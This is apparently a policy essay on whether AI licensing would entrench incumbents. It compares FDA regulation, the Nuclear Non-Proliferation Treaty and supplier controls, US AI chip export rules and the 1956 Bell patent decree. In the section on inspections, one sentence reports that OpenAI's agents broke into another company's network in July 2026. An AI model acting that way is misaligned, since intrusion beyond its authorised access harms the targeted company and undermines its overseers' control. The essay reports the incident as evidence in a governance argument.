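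Their lawsuit fits poorly with the theory that incumbents want licences, but it fits Salop and Scheffman's theory, because customers have a substitute, illegal e-cigarettes, that escapes the rule. Unlike Wheeler's pirate radio stations, illegal e-cigarettes reach a mass market, because ordinary shops sell them and they come in flavours that the legal brands do not offer.

If the US licensed AI models, licensed companies would probably keep their large business customers, because a hospital or a bank would not knowingly run an illegal model. But individuals and small firms could download an open-weight model from abroad more easily than a smoker can buy an imported e-cigarette, because the download would not pass through customs. The models with the fewest safeguards might then spread most widely among the people least likely to use them carefully.

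### How the three systems compare

| | Drugs | Medical devices | E-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a newcomer | Over $1 billion for some new drugs; a few million for a generic | About $75 million in class III, $24 million in class II | A separate product application for every flavour and strength |
| Published criteria | Established over decades | Good where the FDA has issued guidance | The FDA judged flavours by a standard it had not properly adopted |
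| Use of earlier evidence | Yes, after a waiting period | In class II, by comparison with a product on sale | Mainly for products similar to those sold in 2007 |

The device costs come from a survey, cited by Rogers, of 204 mostly young companies, which have some reason to exaggerate. By their figures, meeting the FDA's requirements accounts for about four-fifths of the $94 million cost of developing a class III device. In the invented AI example at the start, the licence cost 4% as much as the model. The argument that fixed compliance costs keep out small companies is therefore far stronger for devices than for frontier AI, where the main obstacle is the cost of computing.

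Delay would hurt an AI company more than it hurts a device maker. The pioneer's extra delay of 7.2 months cost a device maker about 7% of its development budget. The AI company in the example loses 5% of its remaining revenue every month, so the same delay would cut its expected revenue from $700 million to about $484 million, and it would not build the model. An AI office that copied the FDA's review times would therefore harm competition more than the FDA does, even if it charged no fees.

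Clear published criteria seem to help newcomers in all three systems, because established companies can learn from experience what an agency expects, while newcomers depend on what it publishes. Publishing criteria also costs less than a subsidy. This is harder for AI because some of the most important tests, such as the NSA's test of hacking ability, are secret for good reasons. An agency could still publish what evidence it expects and how it weighs that evidence without revealing the test questions.

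All three systems control sales in the United States but do not stop other countries from developing products. Indian companies became major suppliers of American generics after Hatch–Waxman made approval affordable. European device rules were more lenient for many years, so companies could launch there first and bring the product to America later. The FDA's strictness may have delayed American patients' access somewhat, but it did not keep foreign industries from growing, and foreign e-cigarette companies also took most of the American market.

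### Safety and the trust of buyers

Approval can also increase competition by reassuring buyers who cannot judge a product themselves and might otherwise refuse to buy from an unknown company. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tested this by comparing the United States with the European Union, which demanded less evidence before a medical device went on sale. They found signs that doctors learned something useful from the stricter American tests, but the tests also raised the cost of entry and delayed new products.

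A later version of the paper estimates how these effects balance. By its estimates, without any information from required tests, buyers would face so much risk that the market would shut down. American requirements were close to the best level, and more testing before sale could have raised the benefits of the European market by 20%. These figures depend on a model of how doctors learn, and they concern devices that go inside people's bodies, where buyers are unusually cautious. But they show that removing a test does not always help entrants.

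Something similar might be true of AI. A bank that would not trust an unknown developer's own safety claims might buy its model if the model had passed the same official test as Claude or GPT. OpenAI and Anthropic need such a certificate less because their customers already know them. But the certificate would help newcomers only if buyers believed it predicted how a model would behave, and no test for general-purpose models yet has the standing of a clinical trial.

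## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a division between states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was meant to stop more countries from developing nuclear weapons. It leaves five states with nuclear weapons and forbids every other member to acquire them. People who want an international AI authority often cite the treaty as a model, while critics cite it as proof that such an authority would lock in today's leaders.

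### The bargain

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five countries met that condition: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China first tested a device in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. The treaty is stricter than a licence, because a country that first tests a weapon after that date cannot apply for the same status.

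The other members promised not to make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. They also agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The five have no duty to accept inspectors. Their main obligation is not to hand over weapons or help anyone else build them.

In return, the non-nuclear states received two promises. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help others develop it where they can, especially in developing countries. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

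Neither promise has a deadline, an amount of money or a penalty. The duties of the non-nuclear states were much more exact. The first members had 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to start negotiating their inspection agreements, and those agreements had to take effect within another eighteen months. Article V made one fairly precise promise, that non-nuclear states could have nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, at a price that excluded research costs. That promise proved worthless because such explosions turned out to be impractical.

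Disarmament has been partial. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mainly because the United States and Russia retired most of theirs. All five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty still have arsenals, and the last treaty limiting those of the United States and Russia expired in February 2026.

### India's charge of nuclear apartheid

India refused to sign the treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the 1998 tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in the journal *Foreign Affairs* (Singh, 1998). He asked why nuclear weapons should be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states safer. He thought the treaty divided the world arbitrarily into haves and have-nots.

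Singh's more original point was that most countries without nuclear weapons relied on another country's for protection. American weapons protected Japan, South Korea and Australia, and a security framework that included four nuclear powers stretched "from Vancouver to Vladivostok". By his account, only Africa and southern Asia were left out. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and Singh accused China of supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme with impunity. He wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries.

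Singh was defending tests his own government had just carried out, and other South Asians disputed his argument. Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, replied that India had been safer before the tests than ten years earlier, and that India's own doctrine called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests partly to a strong public desire for international recognition. If so, the treaty may have made the bomb more attractive to India by reserving it for an official group of great powers.

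### What the non-nuclear states gained

A country that gives up nuclear weapons gains if its neighbours give them up too and inspectors check that they have. This is the best argument for the treaty's bargain, and it explains why nearly every country signed, including many that could have built a bomb. A start-up that cannot get an AI licence, by contrast, gains very little when other start-ups are also refused one.

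Argentina and Brazil, for example, each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities, and both later joined the NPT. They evidently valued mutual restraint, although their own agreement came first.

The bargain was worth much less to India because China, its neighbour, could keep its nuclear weapons. In general, the bargain offers least to a country that borders a recognised nuclear power and has no nuclear ally. Ukraine, for example, gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, but Russia later invaded it.

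### The 25-year term

The NPT began with a fixed term, but this was a weaker limit than a sunset clause such as Colorado's, under which licensing boards close unless lawmakers renew them. Article X of the treaty called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not end the treaty immediately, and a majority of members could decide for all of them.

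In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and several other developing countries had preferred a series of fixed terms, which would have let them reconsider if the five did not disarm. The five had only five votes among more than 170 members, so they could not have imposed the result by themselves. Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute the extension partly to a shared view that more nuclear-weapon states would be bad for international security. Thomas Graham led the American campaign for the extension, so one would expect him to stress agreement over pressure. Singh thought the extension had been forced on the world.

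The non-nuclear states won concessions for their votes, including a commitment to finish a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Negotiators finished it on time, but by then the non-nuclear states had given up their best means of pressing for more, and the treaty has never come into force.

States without nuclear weapons cannot easily change the treaty either. An amendment needs a majority of members that includes all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can block a change to the 1967 date. A dissatisfied member can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. By this test the treaty entrenched the leading states, because their legal privilege is now permanent and each can veto its removal.

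### Supplier controls and India's exemption

India made its 1974 explosive with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven countries that exported nuclear technology responded by meeting privately in London to agree on common rules. The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members.

The NPT requires inspections of any nuclear material or equipment that a member sells to a non-nuclear state. In 1992 the suppliers agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear states that let inspectors see all their nuclear activities. They also agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, since either can produce material for a bomb. A country can therefore keep every promise in the NPT and still find no one willing to sell it an enrichment plant. Its rights as a buyer under Article IV of the treaty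 are limited by a group in which it may have no vote.

India suffered most from these rules, because it would not open its military facilities. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the suppliers exempted it. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, let inspectors into the civilian ones, and continue its pause on nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and could buy uranium and reactors abroad again. Pakistan wanted the same treatment but did not get it.

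The exemption shows that an entrant can get past supplier controls if it is a large market and the leading state wants it as a partner. India still does not have equal status, because the NPT does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state and, since 2016, China has blocked its application to join the suppliers' group, which decides by consensus.

India spent 34 years largely shut out of nuclear trade. Kapoor and Zutshi, two Indian writers, argue that being denied technology changed how India developed nuclear technology but not what it achieved. This is true of its weapons but less true of its power stations, which still produce only about 3% of the country's electricity. Supplier controls are only one reason for that low share.

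### Technical cooperation and the fuel bank

The IAEA runs a technical cooperation programme that helps about 150 countries with work such as cancer radiotherapy, crop breeding and groundwater studies. Its main fund has a target of roughly €100 million a year in voluntary contributions, or well under €1 million per country. The work is useful, but it does little to narrow the gap in the technologies that the suppliers restrict. It is also a poor reward for joining the NPT, because Pakistan receives help without having joined.

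A state without nuclear weapons can still reach the front of the civilian nuclear industry. South Korea bought its first reactors from abroad in the 1970s, and in 2009 it won a contract to build four in the United Arab Emirates. Japan, Germany and Brazil enrich uranium under inspection. The treaty and the supplier controls slowed some countries down but did not reserve nuclear power for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

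The IAEA's fuel bank was meant to keep enrichment from spreading further. A country that depends on imported fuel may worry that a supplier will cut it off for political reasons, and may build its own enrichment plant as insurance. The agency therefore bought a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large reactor, and has stored it in Kazakhstan since 2019. Donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, gave about $150 million for it. A member state whose supply fails can buy from the reserve at the market price if it accepts inspections of all its nuclear material.

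Some developing countries suspected that the fuel bank was a way to persuade them to give up their right to enrich uranium, so its rules do not require buyers to do so. No country is known to have used the bank. This may mean that it reassures countries without being needed, or that the ordinary market was already reliable. The bank offers countries fuel but not the ability to make it. An AI treaty that gave poorer countries access to finished models would likewise offer them the models but not the ability to build their own.

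### Who has acquired or given up weapons since 1968

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today.

| Country | Relation to the treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Probably built its first weapons by 1967; has never confirmed it |
| India | Never joined | Tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tested in 1998 |
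| North Korea | Joined in 1985, left in 2003 | First tested in 2006 |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built six weapons, then dismantled them before joining |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Joined in 1993–94 | Inherited Soviet warheads and sent them to Russia by 1996 |

Apart from the five recognised powers, no country is known to have tested a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the treaty. This is limited evidence that the treaty works, because countries that badly wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out, and three of the nine nuclear-armed states did. Some members still tried to build one in secret. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that exposing Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and informants.

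Other forces also kept the number of nuclear-armed states down. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, to abandon their weapons programmes. South Africa disarmed as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. The treaty probably mattered most to countries that could have built a bomb but were undecided, because it gave them some confidence that their neighbours would not build one.

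The treaty entrenched the five recognised nuclear powers more firmly in law than in practice. Four other countries have nuclear weapons, though the United States and Russia still own nearly nine-tenths of the world's warheads. Unlike a company that uses a safety rule to conceal its self-interest, the treaty's supporters admit that its whole purpose is to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. Supporters of AI licensing usually describe entrenchment as a side effect they would like to avoid.

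### Proposals for an AI equivalent

In 2023, OpenAI called for an international authority modelled on the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several adapt the NPT's bargain. One, "Chips for Peace", proposes that leading states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold chips from countries that stay out. Another, "NPT+", would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of states, with rules on its use and a share of the benefits for the rest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and its inspectors among the strongest precedents, and the draft AI treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) models its first article on the NPT's.

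In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one of the works in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

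Some writers in developing countries draw a similar lesson. In a Pakistani newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) argues that arms control has succeeded only between equals, while the United States wants a two-year lead before it talks to China. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* is more hopeful because it regards the two countries as already close to parity. On this view, a treaty would become more likely as China catches up. That treaty would be between two incumbents and would leave everyone else out.

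### Objections from developing countries

At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that if a few countries set the pace and use restrictions to hold the others back, existing divides will widen and a safety agenda can become a strategy of exclusion. Pakistan never joined the NPT and was subject to nuclear suppliers' restrictions for decades.

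India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN that each nation has a right to develop its own models (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia". Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, which resembles the promise in Article IV. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo objected to receiving rules that developing countries had not helped to write (Reuters, in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

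China has made the same complaint for longer. At the Security Council in 2023, its ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct others (South China Morning Post, *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*). In June 2026, it promoted a global AI cooperation organisation while the G7 was discussing which "trusted partners" should have American models (Stan 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates*). China has an interest in this argument because it is the main target of American restrictions. Its objection to exclusive clubs is also selective, since it is one of the five privileged states under the NPT and the country that keeps India out of the suppliers' group.

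The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Fable and Mythos revived memories in India of the technology denials of the nuclear era. Kapoor and Zutshi made this comparison and pointed out that being one of Anthropic's largest markets gave India no control. Seth (2026) reports in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* that the Indian government later said the United States had promised continued access. Like the nuclear exemption of 2008, the promise went to a country that the United States wanted on its side against China, and a smaller country could not count on the same treatment.

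Supporters of international control have several replies. In September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, common standards and a possible international institution, and 22 leaders backed it at its launch. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the best argument for including poorer countries is that a regime with gaps would not work, because bad actors can move to the countries it leaves out. If that is right, those countries have some bargaining power. Not every African or Asian writer wants wider access. ISS African Futures would end the release of open-weight frontier models because someone can still switch off a closed model. But whoever has that power would usually be in the United States or China, which is what worried India in June.

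Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, supports a temporary pause in frontier development with independent inspectors, but objects that a pause alone would freeze the existing hierarchy. He would combine the pause with wider access, public computing power and a fixed review date. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the excluded countries would be wise to insist that the pause end on the review date unless they vote to renew it.

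For now, the obstacle to any such deal is the United States, which rejected international AI controls at the September meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

### Where the comparison fails

A country can give up nuclear weapons and still keep nearly everything of economic value in nuclear technology. AI is harder to divide this way, since a model that finds security flaws in a power company's software can also write software for a bank. Countries outside an AI club would therefore give up much more than non-nuclear states did in 1968. How much more depends on whether they lose the right to build models or the right to use them. The IMF estimates that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade. Most of that would presumably come from using models, so a reliable promise of access could preserve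 much of it. But the record of Article IV and the decision of June 2026 both give reason to doubt that such a promise would be reliable.

The second difference is that frontier AI models are soon surpassed. A bomb of 1967 design can still destroy a city, but a frontier model from 2026 will be ordinary within a year or two. An AI treaty's effect would depend on what it limited.

| What the treaty limits | Leading states | States behind them |
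|---|---|---|
| Only states that were not at the frontier by a set date | Keep improving | Fall further behind every year |
| All training of new models, everywhere | Stop | Stop, with the gap unchanged |
| Capability, with the same ceiling for everyone | Stop at the ceiling | Can catch up to the ceiling |

The first row copies the NPT but would be far harsher for AI than the original. The second is the frozen hierarchy that Mithun MK fears. The third would weaken the leaders' position. If the cost of a given capability halves every six months, as in Salvador's *Certified Safe*, a model that cost $1 billion when the ceiling took effect would cost about $1 million five years later, which many countries could afford. This falling cost would also make the ceiling very hard to police, so the leaders might then ask for supplier controls, as nuclear exporters did after 1974.

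Inspections under an AI safety treaty would also have to work differently. The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, because the NPT's purpose is to stop the weapons from spreading. With AI, part of the danger comes from laboratories in the leading states themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network, though no foreign power had acquired them. Inspectors would need to start with the leading states, which would make the treaty less one-sided than the NPT but much harder for those states to accept.

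Governments owned the nuclear arsenals of 1968, whereas private companies own the best AI models. A treaty that recognised the United States and China as the only frontier states would protect their companies from foreign entrants, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete with each other at home. Either government would also struggle to keep a promise to share the technology. The US government cut off foreign users of Fable with one letter, but to make Anthropic serve Nigerian hospitals at a price they could afford, it would have to pay the company or pass a law.

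## US export licences for AI chips

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to send the best ones to China. In January 2025 the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the requirement to the whole world and set limits on sales to about 120 countries, including India and Poland. It dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

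### Who has the computing power

About 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimated these shares mainly from customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger by number of chips, about 18%, because many of its chips are weak.

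These figures show where the chips are, not who owns them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Ownership also differs from use, since Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their computing power and Chinese companies rent some abroad.

Most other countries have very little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that all the major AI data centres reported in Europe together appear to hold less than one Amazon site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large site in operation. The Diffusion Rule would have exempted all three countries from its limits, so American licences cannot explain their shortage. The paper's financial model suggests that slow permits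 and grid connections matter most. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

### How the Diffusion Rule sorted countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, wrote the AI diffusion rule. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions that depended on the country (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025).

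Eighteen allies were exempt from the limits, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect licences to be refused. All other countries, including Israel, Singapore, the Gulf states and the other 17 EU members, were in a middle group subject to the limits.

BIS measured the limits in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800. Each middle country could import 790 million in total from 2025 to 2027:

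790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

That is 0.25% of the world total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around 20 million H100s. A country would have reached its limit with about 22,000 of Nvidia's faster B200 chips.

### What Poland could have bought

The well-known 50,000 figure applied only to ordinary licences. Poland, an EU and NATO member in the middle group, would have had four ways to get chips.

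| Route | Limit, in H100s | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 1,700 per buyer per year | Most Polish buyers |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for the whole country to the end of 2027 | Any approved buyer |
| National approval | 320,000 per company to the end of 2027 | Data-centre operators, including Polish ones, that met American security conditions |
| Universal approval | 7% of the company's AI computing power worldwide | Operators based in the United States or an exempt country |

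Suppose Poland had wanted a cluster of 60,000 H100s for its own developers. Ordinary licences would have covered at most 50,000 for the whole country. The Polish government could have doubled that limit by signing a security agreement with Washington, or a Polish operator could have applied for national approval. The rule would therefore have allowed a cluster of that size only on American conditions.

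Large American cloud companies had an easier route. With universal approval, a company that owned 2 million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in Poland, and more in other middle countries, without applying for each shipment. A small American cloud company with 20,000 chips could have put only 1,400 in Poland this way. Polish companies could not get universal approval. The rule would have favoured incumbent cloud companies over small ones, and American companies over Polish ones.

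BIS also required companies with universal approval to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and the exempt countries. Of these companies, the American ones had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted published weights, and closed models weaker than the best published one. An American developer would have needed a licence to put a controlled model on a Polish company's servers, but not to put it in an American cloud company's data centre in Warsaw.

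### Objections and the official defence

Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The rule would have divided the EU's single market, since a start-up in Warsaw would have faced a national limit that its competitor in Berlin did not. China's commerce ministry also condemned the rule.

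Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Oracle's Ken Glueck argued that it would shrink the market for American companies and give the rest to Chinese companies. Both companies stood to lose sales, and Oracle was planning a large investment in Malaysia, which was in the middle group of countries. Microsoft's objection is more telling, because it could probably have obtained universal approval and gained an advantage over foreign cloud companies. Its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to remove the limits on the middle group, arguing that those countries would turn to China. He wanted to keep the security standards, which Microsoft could meet.

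Anthropic supported the rule and wanted a lower limit on the size of orders exempt from licensing. Its motive could have been self-interest or fear of China's government, as could OpenAI's when it later asked for stronger export controls.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* defended the controls as necessary for national security and the exceptions as a way to ease exports to low-risk destinations. Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries, and worldwide licences would have made large diversions easier to notice. Officials also expected few countries to want close to 50,000 chips. That expectation was reasonable for most of the 120 countries, but not for Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which were planning very large data centres. The EU announced in February 2025 that it would support "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A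 single gigafactory in Poland would have exceeded the ordinary limit.

### From withdrawal to the rules of late 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It also promised to repeal the rule formally (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The repeal took another 18 months, and companies were unsure which requirements still applied. In May 2026, BIS had to clarify that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, as they had since 2023 (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

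In January 2026, BIS loosened its policy on China itself in one respect. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Better chips remained off limits. The revision also limits a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to American customers. When American buyers move on to a newer chip, the limit on the old one stops growing, so licensed supplies to China stay behind what Americans are buying.

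The Gulf states benefited from the change. Trump announced large data-centre deals on a visit there in May 2025, and that November the Commerce Department let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Each permit alone exceeded the limit that the Diffusion Rule would have set on ordinary licences for a whole country. The permits went to countries that the United States wanted as partners, as India's exemption from nuclear supplier controls had in 2008.

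BIS finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, through a new rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting access to chips they cannot import.

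The new rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling, but it exempts buyers owned by American companies. The table compares this rule with the Diffusion Rule and omits the separate restrictions on Chinese customers.

| Buyer in | Diffusion Rule, had it taken effect | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | No national limit | No licence |
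| Poland | National limit, with exceptions | No licence |
| Malaysia | National limit, with exceptions | Licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company |
| United Arab Emirates | National limit, with exceptions | Licence, with no fixed national limit |
| China | Refusal expected | Case-by-case review up to about the H200; refusal expected above it |

Members of Congress have proposed going further. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to renting chips over the internet, whereas the November rule regulates the sale of chips to the data centre. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual chip sales to China, as it can with arms sales, and the Chip Security Act would require technology that reveals a chip's location. The GAIN AI Act would make chip makers serve American customers first, which could help American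 start-ups as well as incumbents. The Senate included it in a defence bill in 2025, but the final version left it out. Any of these bills that hasn't become law by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

### Effects on China

The controls were meant to deny chips to China, and China does have fewer than it would otherwise have bought. It accounted for a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the controls, and has had about 10% of computing power since 2022. China's share would probably have fallen anyway, because American spending on data centres has grown so fast. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

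The controls have done less to preserve the American lead in models. China has about one-seventh as much computing power as the United States, yet its best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American one in December 2026. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference with efficient training methods and perhaps distillation. Computing power also limits how many customers a company can serve. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, by Epoch AI's estimate, though lower prices may explain some of the gap.

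The controls clearly gave Chinese chip makers more customers, but separate American controls on chipmaking machines and memory have limited how many chips they can make. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips now have more than half of their home market, partly because Nvidia could sell so little there. The Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. Critics often say that the controls accelerated Chinese chipmaking. Production is a better test of that claim than market share, and it remains small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

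Smuggling has considerably weakened the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power and thirteen times the ordinary limit for Poland. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, because renting them was generally legal before November 2026.

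Routes around the export controls are hard to close. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traces restricted chips through university purchases, shipments via South-East Asia and a company that imported $4.6 billion worth. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by so much. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) reports that American officials are increasingly interested in checking where chips are after they are sold, which might allow looser rules for honest buyers in countries like Malaysia.

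### Effects on third countries

The exemption excludes Malaysian companies mostly as a side effect of the effort to stop smuggling. A Malaysian cloud company now has to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same town does not need. A six-month wait would cost it around $250 million if its data centre lost as much from delay as the American one modelled by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. The exemption makes sense for enforcement because Washington can more easily punish an American company that resells chips, but it also protects American cloud companies, which already own most of the world's AI computing power. BIS could reduce this effect by offering the same exemption to foreign operators that accept inspections.

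The advantage the Diffusion Rule would have given the United States is harder to excuse as a side effect. Requiring a company to keep half of its computing power in the United States would have done little to stop chip smuggling in Malaysia. The requirement was meant to keep the most powerful AI in the country, and it would have slowed friendly countries as well as China. Nobody can measure by how much, because the rule never took effect.

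There is also little evidence that the American rules pushed other countries to build their own capacity. France and Australia are planning gigawatt-scale data centres, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect these at best to match what the leading companies built years earlier. The Gulf states had ambitious plans before 2025, and the EU was already worried about its dependence on American technology. Most of these projects rely on American chips, so they add computing power but leave the country subject to American export licences. Only China has responded with a large AI chip industry, and it was trying to build one well before 2022.

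The chip controls do not stop anyone in the United States from training a model. They may make it slightly easier for American start-ups to get chips, because foreign buyers compete for fewer of them. The controls mainly affect competition between countries, and between American and foreign cloud companies.

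## Duties to share access with competitors and other countries

Open-access provisions, which require incumbents to share with everyone else, have a well-studied precedent in the American telephone industry. In 1956 the Bell System settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free. Start-ups made good use of the patents, but only outside telecommunications.

### The Bell patents

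AT&T, Bell's parent company, controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90% of American telephone equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor. In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department wanted Bell kept whole because it relied on Bell Labs for military research, and the case ended in a consent decree, a court-approved settlement. Bell kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license 7,820 patents royalty-free, 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. It had previously charged 1% to 6% of the sales price.

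Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the decree led to a lasting rise in invention, but only outside telecommunications. In their 2017 working paper, they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, since a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. They compared each Bell patent with non-Bell patents from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit.

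Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. Citations to Bell's patents rose above those to the other group in 1955, when companies already expected the settlement, and the gap closed around 1960 as the patents expired. Over those years other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they otherwise would have. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had agreements to use Bell's patents, so the decree gave them nothing new, and they did not cite Bell any more than before. That makes it unlikely that Bell's technology happened to become more useful in 1955.

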